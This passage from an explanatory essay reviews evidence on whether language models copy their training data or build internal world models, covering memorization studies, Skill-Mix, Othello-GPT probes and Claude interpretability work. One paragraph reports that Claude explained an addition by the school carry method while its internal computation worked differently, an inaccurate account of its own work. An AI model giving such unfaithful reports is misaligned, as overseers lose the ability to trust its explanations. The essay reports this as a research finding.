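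McCoy and colleagues developed the method in a 2023 study with a set of analyses called RAVEN. Merrill, whose theorems about assertions came up above, followed with colleagues in 2024, using a search tool called Rusty-DAWG. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, applied it to OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public training data. They looked only at lengths of four to six, because almost every shorter sequence already occurs in a large corpus and almost every longer one doesn't. These are the shares of new six-token-or-word sequences for OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

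| Task | Reference answers | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a children's story | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Writing a line of poetry | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Solving a practical problem with everyday objects | 80% | 75% | 78% |

Padmakumar and colleagues use the reference answers from the task datasets as a stand-in for average human writing, though an imperfect one, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories. By this measure, the model copies about as much as the references do. Padmakumar and colleagues still conclude that untuned models are less novel than people, because their overall score combines originality with quality, and the models scored lower on quality. Increasing model size from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters changed originality by only about 3% on the stories and the practical problems, but raised it by 20% on the poetry.

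Professional writers reuse less wording found on the web than language models do. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a "Creativity Index". For each of a range of sequence lengths, the index takes the share of a text's words that aren't part of any sequence found on the web, then adds up those shares. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher than language models on average. For novels, humans scored 52.2% higher when only exact matches counted and 102.5% higher when close paraphrases counted too, so some of the models' apparently new wording closely paraphrased existing text.

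Lu and colleagues found that post-training lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1% on average, while Padmakumar and colleagues found that it raised originality in all three tasks above. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection rather than the models' own training data. That may be right, but their own finding comes from a single pair of models.

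### Copying in ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google with ordinary requests. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear in a 10-terabyte collection of web pages. The median for people writing the same kinds of text was zero. But 50 characters is short ("to the best of my knowledge, there is no evidence that" has 54), and long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

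The models' explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as their creative writing, and encyclopedia entries reached 27%. Some of the overlap must be stock phrasing that anyone explaining a familiar subject would use. To check for this, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorization plays a part too. People also produced some of the most extreme cases. A few plagiarized film reviews raised the average overlap for human reviews to over 7%.

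How often newer models copy their training data depends heavily on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (June 2026) reports how often an output contains a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. For a model called Comma, the share was 0.9% with generic prompts and 17.7% with no prompt. For OLMo 3, it was 41.4% with no prompt. These percentages count whole outputs, so a long output with one copied paragraph counts the same as one copied in full. The 0.9% figure is the better guide to everyday use, because few people use a chatbot without asking it anything.

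In another recent test, OpenAI models wrote research papers, each from only the title and abstract of a published paper. Some of the published papers dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that the generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, apart from wording in the abstract. The test compared each generated paper only with its original, so it would have missed text copied from other sources.

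Finding a match is also not the same as finding a source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data and shows the user documents that share wording with an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the example of a Tolkien-style story in which "I'm going on an adventure" also occurs in Hobbit fan fiction. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and one line of its working was in the post-training data word for word:

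$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210$$

Anyone who does this calculation correctly may write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the output.

New wording can also be poor. In tests by Padmakumar and colleagues, sampling more randomly always made OLMo-7B's text more original, but past a certain point the text got worse. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers on human and machine text. The experts were more likely to consider an expression creative if it had high n-gram novelty, but about 91% of expressions in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. N-gram novelty also compares an output only with the corpus, so it can't be used to tell whether many chatbots are giving the same new answer.

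### What models memorize

A model can reproduce far more passages from its training data than it does in ordinary use. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. It counted a passage from the training corpus as memorized if the model could reproduce 50 tokens of it exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the memorized share of the sampled passages by 19 percentage points.

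To check whether larger models are simply better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues ran the same passages through GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40% because it had memorized many of the passages. The sample deliberately contained many repeated passages, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to the whole corpus. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

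Repetition mattered as much as size. The models rarely reproduced a passage that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies, up to 900. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorization, but Carlini and colleagues still found some memorized passages that had very few copies.

The need for a comparison model is clearest with computer code, where many functions have an obvious way to be written. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word. A reference model with less exposure to the functions did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by OLMo-3-32B but not by the reference model. The rate of such memorization was up to 50% lower in a version with 7 billion parameters.

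Exact matching also misses some memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. Larger models also memorized more text when such near-exact copies were counted.

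Averages over a corpus can hide a book that a model holds almost whole. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters are public. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it held nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The next table gives the share of two books that lies in passages which a model reproduces exactly with a probability of at least 1%:

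| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain the gap between them on *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would reproduce more of popular books because parts of them also appear elsewhere. Their results for Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, fit that explanation. In the book they examined most closely, Phi 4 could reproduce only widely quoted passages, from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. As a check, they ran the same test on novels published after Llama 3.1's training ended and found nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

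### How much can a model store?

If a model can hold one novel, perhaps it holds everything and researchers have only found a small part. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tested this by measuring how much information fits into the parameters. Their definition uses compression. Let $H(x)$ be the number of bits needed to write down a text $x$, and $H(x\mid\hat\theta)$ the number needed by someone who has the trained model $\hat\theta$ to help. The model's information about the text is the saving:

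$$\text{mem}(x,\hat\theta)=H(x)-H(x\mid\hat\theta)$$

With English text, part of the saving comes from general knowledge of English, so Morris and colleagues first trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or $64\times\log_2 2048=704$ bits. As the number of strings grew, the total saving rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

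They then repeated the experiment with web text. Once there was more text than the models could store, the models retained less about individual passages and got better at predicting text outside the training data. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to rely on what the passages have in common. With enough text and no duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones.

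Not all studies arrive at 3.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits, and a similar experiment with random data in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78. Morris and colleagues also measured the ceiling on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a commercial model is a long extrapolation.

Take Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be:

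$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6\approx2.9\times10^{10}\text{ bits}\approx3.6\text{ gigabytes}$$

The training text needs a compressed size too. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote a formula for how prediction error falls as models and corpora grow. It has a floor of 1.61 per token, which even a perfect model could not beat because writers have real choices about what comes next. If the formula uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is about 2.3 bits:

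$$1.5\times10^{13}\times2.3\approx3.5\times10^{13}\text{ bits}\approx4.3\text{ terabytes}$$

The compressed text is about 1,200 times larger than what the model can store. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at around 7 terabytes on disk, which would be about 1,900 times the model's capacity. The corpus wouldn't fit even if the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter were too low. The whole model takes up 32 gigabytes on disk, so it could hold less than 1% of the corpus even if every bit of the file stored text.

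A language model therefore can't contain its whole corpus and look up passages in it, but it has room for many individual books. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or roughly 70,000 tokens, and would compress at the same rate to about 20 kilobytes. A model with a capacity of 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 180,000 novels of that length if it stored nothing else. Lack of space doesn't explain why a model holds *1984* but not *Sandman Slim*.

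The calculation also covers only exact storage. The writer Ted Chiang has compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, a copy that keeps the gist and loses the detail, and a count of bits can't rule out that kind of copying. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that models compress their training data and sometimes repeat it, but rejects the conclusion that they "just memorize" it. He thinks a focus on verbatim text draws attention away from a more common problem, the uncredited borrowing of arguments and methods. He doesn't measure how common this borrowing is, and n-gram searches would not detect it.

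### More combinations than any corpus contains

Arora and Goyal use a counting argument to address whether models produce new structure. If there are 1,000 basic language skills, such as using a metaphor or working out whom "they" refers to, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them and about 8 trillion ways to choose five. With tens of thousands of skills, the combinations outnumber the texts in any corpus. A model that can handle even a tenth of these combinations must therefore handle many that were not in its training data.

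They also argue that ordinary training should produce this ability. Their argument assumes that understanding a text takes $k$ skills, which nature draws at random, and that a model makes mistakes on a small fraction of texts. Because the skills are mixed at random, a model that was bad at many of them would make mistakes on many texts, so this model must be fairly good at most skills. Joining two texts gives a double text that involves $k$ random *pairs* of skills. The model fails on double texts about twice as often, because a mistake in either half counts. If its error rate on single texts then halves, it does as well on double texts as it used to do on single ones. The same reasoning shows that it is then as good at most pairs of skills as it was at single skills.

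According to the formula for prediction error, increasing a model's parameters and training data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable part of its error. The larger model should therefore handle pairs of skills as well as the smaller one handled single skills, and after another tenfold increase it should handle groups of four.

The argument assumes that the formula keeps holding, that the avoidable prediction error closely tracks mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the text, and that each text uses a random set of skills. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because in real texts legal reasoning often comes with Latin phrases and seldom with rhyme. The theory also covers only the ability to understand a combination of skills, and being able to write one is a further step.

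*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine several skills in a short text. It picked $k$ skills at random from a list of 101 and one topic from a list of 100, then asked a model to write about the topic in at most $k-1$ sentences, using all the skills. One request was for a passage about duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who claimed that victory was as certain as an object's fall and that only uneven ground could cause a loss. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill request.

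GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of the combinations with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six, counting the best of three attempts. A stricter version of the test left out common skills and gave no credit when the text named a skill outright. On that version, GPT-4's rate fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six. GPT-3.5 and Xwin-LM-70B were the only other models to take the stricter version with five skills, and neither got full marks on any combination. Only GPT-4 took it with six.

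To estimate how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen, let $p_s$ be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, $p_t$ the share that concern a given topic, and $L$ the number of sentences in the corpus. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of examples of a given combination is at most:

$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L\quad\text{with}\quad p_s=0.0144,\;p_t=0.0022,\;L=5\times10^{10}$$

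A combination of four skills is expected to appear in the corpus 4.7 times, so the corpus could easily contain every combination, and success would not show that the model had produced a new one. For five skills the expected number is 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations appear in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least 5 of those 12 percentage points came from combinations that were new to it. For six skills the expected number is 0.001, so nearly all of the successes must have been on new combinations.

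The result for five skills is fragile, because it would fail if five-skill combinations were just twice as common as estimated. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and rhetorical tricks probably cluster, since a dishonest speech may contain several at once. The six-skill result would fail only if combinations were about 80 times as common as estimated, which is much less likely, but it rests on at most eight successful combinations. The calculation also used a public web collection instead of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not released. GPT-4 graded its own answers, with some human checks. New mathematical proofs, which a later section covers, avoid the grading problem because a program can check them.

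Yu and colleagues took success on unseen combinations of skills as a sign of going beyond a "stochastic parrot". Arora and Goyal similarly describe the parrot view as the claim that everything a model learns to do was already somewhere in its corpus. Bender's version is harder to refute, because her parrot already makes new combinations, as the word table does. But the table can't produce a combination on request. Even if it drew words at random for years, it would be very unlikely to produce four sentences on a set topic that show five requested skills. Skill-Mix therefore counts against the word "haphazardly" in the 2021 definition. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 had any representation of a duel, or only of how people write about one.

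## Do language models represent the things that text describes?

A language model that describes a duel might keep track of who is holding the sword, as a person would, or it might only have learned which phrases people use about duels. Bender and colleagues ruled out the first possibility in 2021 because they believed the training data could not give a machine "any model of the world". Researchers have since looked inside networks for a world model, by which they usually mean an internal state that tracks the things a text is about and that the network uses to produce its output. Finding one would contradict this part of the 2021 paper, but it would not show whether the network recovers what a speaker intends.

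### Probes and interventions

While a network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers revises the list. These numbers are the network's activations. They come without labels, so researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to read a particular fact off them. To find out whether the activations contain the colour of a square on a game board, for example, they run the network on many games, save the activations $x$, and train the probe to predict the colour from $x$. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum for each possible colour $c$ and picks the colour with the highest sum:

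$$\text{predicted colour}=\arg\max_c\; w_c\cdot x$$

They then test the probe on games that it hasn't seen.

A successful probe can still be misleading. If the fact can be calculated from the input, a powerful probe may do the calculation itself. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network and by preferring linear probes, which can't calculate much. The network may also contain the information without ever using it to produce its output.

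An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match. The output should stay the same if the network doesn't use the information, so a change to exactly what the edited fact requires means the network almost certainly relies on those activations. Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than probes, but only for the facts and situations researchers have tested.

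### Othello-GPT

The best-known case uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The training data did not include the board, the colours or the rules, or anything indicating that C4 is next to B4.

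Black moves first. If Black plays C5, this traps the white disc on D5, and the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal only because D5 has just turned black, but the list of moves so far contains only one token, C5. Later in the game, a square may have changed colour several times without appearing in the list again.

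Li and colleagues trained one version of their Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another version without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Tested on sequences it had never seen, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

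They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network does better than one might expect because its activations still carry scrambled traces of the moves. The non-linear probe does far better on the trained networks, so training must have added something. But the linear probe's poor results left some doubt about how much of the non-linear probe's success came from the probe itself rather than the network.

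Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by changing the labels. They trained a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, with up to 99.6% accuracy. This format makes sense in hindsight because the same rules then apply to both players. Earlier linear probes had failed because researchers had labelled the squares by colour, as a human would.

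An intervention on the position above could edit the activations so that D5 reads as white again. On the edited board, C6 is illegal, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No real game can reach this board, because playing C5 always turns D5 black. Li and colleagues tested edits to one square in 1,000 cases where legal play could reach the edited board and 1,000 where it couldn't. They counted as errors any moves in the network's top predictions that were illegal on the edited board, and any legal moves the predictions missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edits.

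Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the probe's own direction $d$, for example the direction for "mine", to the activations in every layer:

$$x' = x+\alpha\, d$$

The edit left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it. Pushing a square toward "empty" could also erase its disc, with 0.02 errors.

The unreachable boards are the strongest part of this evidence because no training game could have shown which moves are legal on them. A stored list of which moves follow which therefore can't explain the result. Like a language model's training data, Othello-GPT's didn't include anyone sharing thoughts with a listener, yet the network still acquired a model of its small world. Bender and colleagues' argument that language models lack a world model therefore doesn't hold for sequence prediction in general.

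The board representation doesn't fully explain Othello-GPT's predictions, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few empty squares are left, most are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms operate at the same time.

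The result also doesn't depend on one network design. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

Othello is still an unusually favourable case. A few rules determine everything that can happen, every token is a legal move, and 20 million games cover a very wide range of possibilities. English text describes a world that, unlike an Othello board, has no fixed set of parts, and some of that text is false.

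### Programs for a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on random programs written in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Each program came with a few examples of the grid before and after it runs, but the examples did not show where the robot was in between. Given new before-and-after grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

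Jin and Rinard then applied a probe to the model's activations while the model was still writing a program. They used it to predict the robot's situation at that point, such as which way the robot would be facing. Over the course of training, the probe got more accurate and the model got better at writing correct programs.

The model might still have stored only the instructions, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's movements from them. To test this, Jin and Rinard invented false meanings for the instructions, so that a command to turn right might turn the robot left. They traced the robot's path again under the false meanings and trained new probes to predict it. If the activations recorded only the instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones. They did clearly worse, so the activations must already have contained some information about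 what the instructions really do.

Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed what the probe had to predict and left the model's activity alone. Their test therefore shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. Karel is also not a counterexample to Bender and Koller's Java argument, because the before-and-after grids provide the link between programs and outputs that the Java corpus lacked. The model seems to have learned on its own what happens between the two grids.

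### Inside a commercial chatbot

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied interventions to a model trained on ordinary language, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons in such models are hard to interpret because each often takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network that imitates the original with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features have an obvious subject, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features drive which others. Because the graph describes the replacement network, they tested it by suppressing or adding the same features in the original model.

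Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so Claude had both a memorized association and something more like an inference.

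The swap shows that an intermediate fact, absent from both the prompt and the answer, helped produce the answer. For this prompt at least, the output depended on a representation of something in the world. But the fact is a single relation between places, and a model could store thousands of such relations without combining them into one map.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This counts against the idea that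 a language model only ever computes a plausible next word. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the world, because selecting the word "rabbit" in advance doesn't require a representation of rabbits.

These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found words the model had chosen in advance in about half of the poems. In the other cases, the model may have worked differently, or the tools may have missed what it was doing.

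Later work at Anthropic looks for this kind of internal content more generally. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a small set of patterns in Claude's activity, each linked to a word that the model is ready to use but may never write. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report which of these patterns are active and call them up on request, but is worse at reporting the rest of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues present evidence that the model uses the patterns for flexible reasoning. If so, unwritten steps like "Texas" are common. But the method searches for patterns tied to words, so it can't show by itself whether the pattern for "bridge" contains anything about bridges beyond how people use the word.

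### What a probe can find in words alone

Much of the other evidence on ordinary language comes from probing models' activations without changing them. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark predicted the locations of cities and the dates of historical figures from a language model's activations. They took this as evidence that the model had learned to represent the real world and not just superficial statistics.

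*World Properties without World Models* (2026) disputes that kind of conclusion. It repeats four published probing analyses with static word embeddings, which give every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Few people would say such a list amounts to a model of the world, but word associations alone contain a good deal of geographic information, because people write "Marseille" near "Mediterranean" and "Oslo" near "snow". A probe for latitude might be detecting only these associations. This objection has little force against the Texas swap, because there the researchers changed the supposed fact and the model's answer changed accordingly.

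A model can also contain information that it makes little use of. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls a representation "inert" when researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. The study introduced new meanings in a prompt and then set tasks that depended on them. Even frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, only sometimes used the new information. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that including a few worked examples in the prompt can get a model to use such representations. A model may therefore fail a task even when a probe can decode the information it needs.

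### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT predicted legal moves, and a probe could read the state of the board from its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues constructed an example in which networks pass both tests but still lack a coherent world model.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, but no map. Nearly every turn the trained networks proposed was possible on the real streets, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

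Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the predictions were consistent with one another. When two taxis bound for the same place arrive at the same corner, the same routes are open to both, however they got there. A network with a proper map should therefore accept the same continuations for both. If the taxis are at different corners, it should accept different ones. Let $q(s)$ be the place where a sequence of turns $s$ ends, for a given destination, and $C(s)$ the set of continuations that the network accepts after it. The requirement is:

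$$q(s)=q(s')\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C(s)=C(s')$$

The networks often broke this rule, especially when two different routes led to the same corner. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by one network's routes. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers where Manhattan has none.

The faults hardly mattered on ordinary trips, but they did when Vafa and colleagues forced detours on a network trained on shortest routes. With detours at about 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, whereas a driver with a map would have found another way.

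Networks trained on random routes through the city handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, although none had a fully coherent map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their consistency tests and one trained on expert games did not. Random play reaches odd positions that experts avoid, so only a network trained on random games has to handle those positions correctly. Human writing is more like expert games, because people write about what they find worth mentioning. This is a reason not to expect language models to be as coherent as the most famous version of Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games.

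### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) put a similar question to physics. It trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the paths of planets very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such paths with a single law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

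Accurate predictions don't show whether the network relies on anything like this law, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of force measurements and had it predict the remaining forces. If the network represented the masses and distances and combined them as Newton did, a few examples should have been enough to extend the law to other planets. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for short formulas to look for the law behind these predictions. The formulas it found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

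The history of astronomy suggests how this is possible. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Someone who knows Kepler's rules can predict where a planet will be next month without any idea of force. A network that had learned such rules would have a model of orbits, though not of gravity, so the network in the experiment may still have had a model of something. But the experiment does show that a network can predict extremely well and still miss the simple law that generated its data. Similarly, even a model trained on a great deal of text might not discover the causes behind what people describe.

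Vafa and colleagues also ran this test on networks trained on Othello. When the networks were trained on new tasks that depended on the board, they tended to treat different boards as the same if those boards allowed the same next moves, which are the only information about the board that matters for predicting the next move.

These networks were much smaller than commercial chatbots and learned from a single kind of data, so chatbots may not share their failures. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) calls the evidence from such closed domains inconsistent. It reports that in natural language, even models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities, and that in naturalistic stories they do so better than people.

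### One model or many local rules?

A network can make good predictions without a single coherent model if it has learned many rules that each cover a small part of the problem. In Othello, such a rule might be "if C5 has just been played, D5 was yours and E5 is mine, then D5 is now mine". Another rule would handle the same pattern one column over, whereas a human player learns one general rule about trapped discs and applies it everywhere. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, reports finding many neurons in Othello-GPT that follow rules roughly like these.

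Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition is similar. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one set of features that estimated the sum as near 92, and another that computed the last digit from a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which matches what people write about addition but not what happened inside the model.

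This is more than a collection of tricks, because the local rule is fairly abstract and works in very different settings. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when Claude had to predict the year of a citation from the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36, and adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped predict the minute at which a measurement ended.

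A network can also use local rules to build a world model. Othello-GPT may use hundreds of separate rules to update its internal board and then use that board to predict legal moves. In that case it does represent the board, but it works out the position piecemeal. In unusual situations, a general procedure should still work, while a collection of rules will fail wherever none of them applies, as may have happened to the taxi networks on their detours.

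Researchers would need a fairly complete account of how a present-day chatbot works to find out which description fits it. Producing such an account was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but in December 2026 Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that the team had spent the past year turning toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey gave practical reasons, such as the need to find out why current models sometimes misbehave. He also noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the reasoning that matters is now hard to observe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

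Some researchers remain optimistic about reverse-engineering neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, it may soon be possible to check whether a chatbot represents facts about a city as one map or as many separate directions.

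On current evidence, the strong claim that no model of the world lies behind a language model's output is false as a general statement. Othello-GPT is a counterexample, since editing its internal representation of the board changes its moves to match, even for boards that no game can produce. The evidence for ordinary language is thinner, but the Texas swap is difficult to explain without some internal representation of where Dallas is. There is much better support for the weaker claim that a model can predict well while its picture of the world is partial, inconsistent or liable to break in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody has shown how far this applies to the largest models of 2026. The taxi networks produced fluent output and passed a probe, yet their directions implied a street map that couldn't exist, so neither result is enough to show that a model's picture of the world is sound.

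## What do reasoning tests and new mathematical proofs show?

The taxi networks failed when Vafa and colleagues forced detours on them, even though the streets and the task stayed the same. Researchers have tested language models in a similar way since at least 2019. They change whatever makes a problem look familiar, keep the required reasoning the same, and compare the scores. A system that works out its answers should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar wording should do worse on the altered version.

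### Removing the familiar cues

Bender and Koller cited two such experiments in 2020. In one, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which a system reads a reason and a claim, then picks the assumption that connects them. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT scored up to 77%, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim reversed so that the other assumption became correct, which made these words equally common in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

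Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. BERT usually treated this kind of overlap as a sign that the second sentence followed, so it scored far below 50% on items where the second sentence didn't follow. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so BERT was following a wrong rule. When the researchers added similar items to its training data, it learned to get most of them right. The failure therefore reflected what BERT had learned from the usual training data rather than a limit on what a network of its kind could learn.

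People also do better on familiar versions of a problem. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, they choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Few succeed when the rule is about letters and numbers. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule with the same logic about the legal drinking age, and nearly three quarters succeeded. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions shows that familiarity matters, but not that the system can only rely on familiarity.

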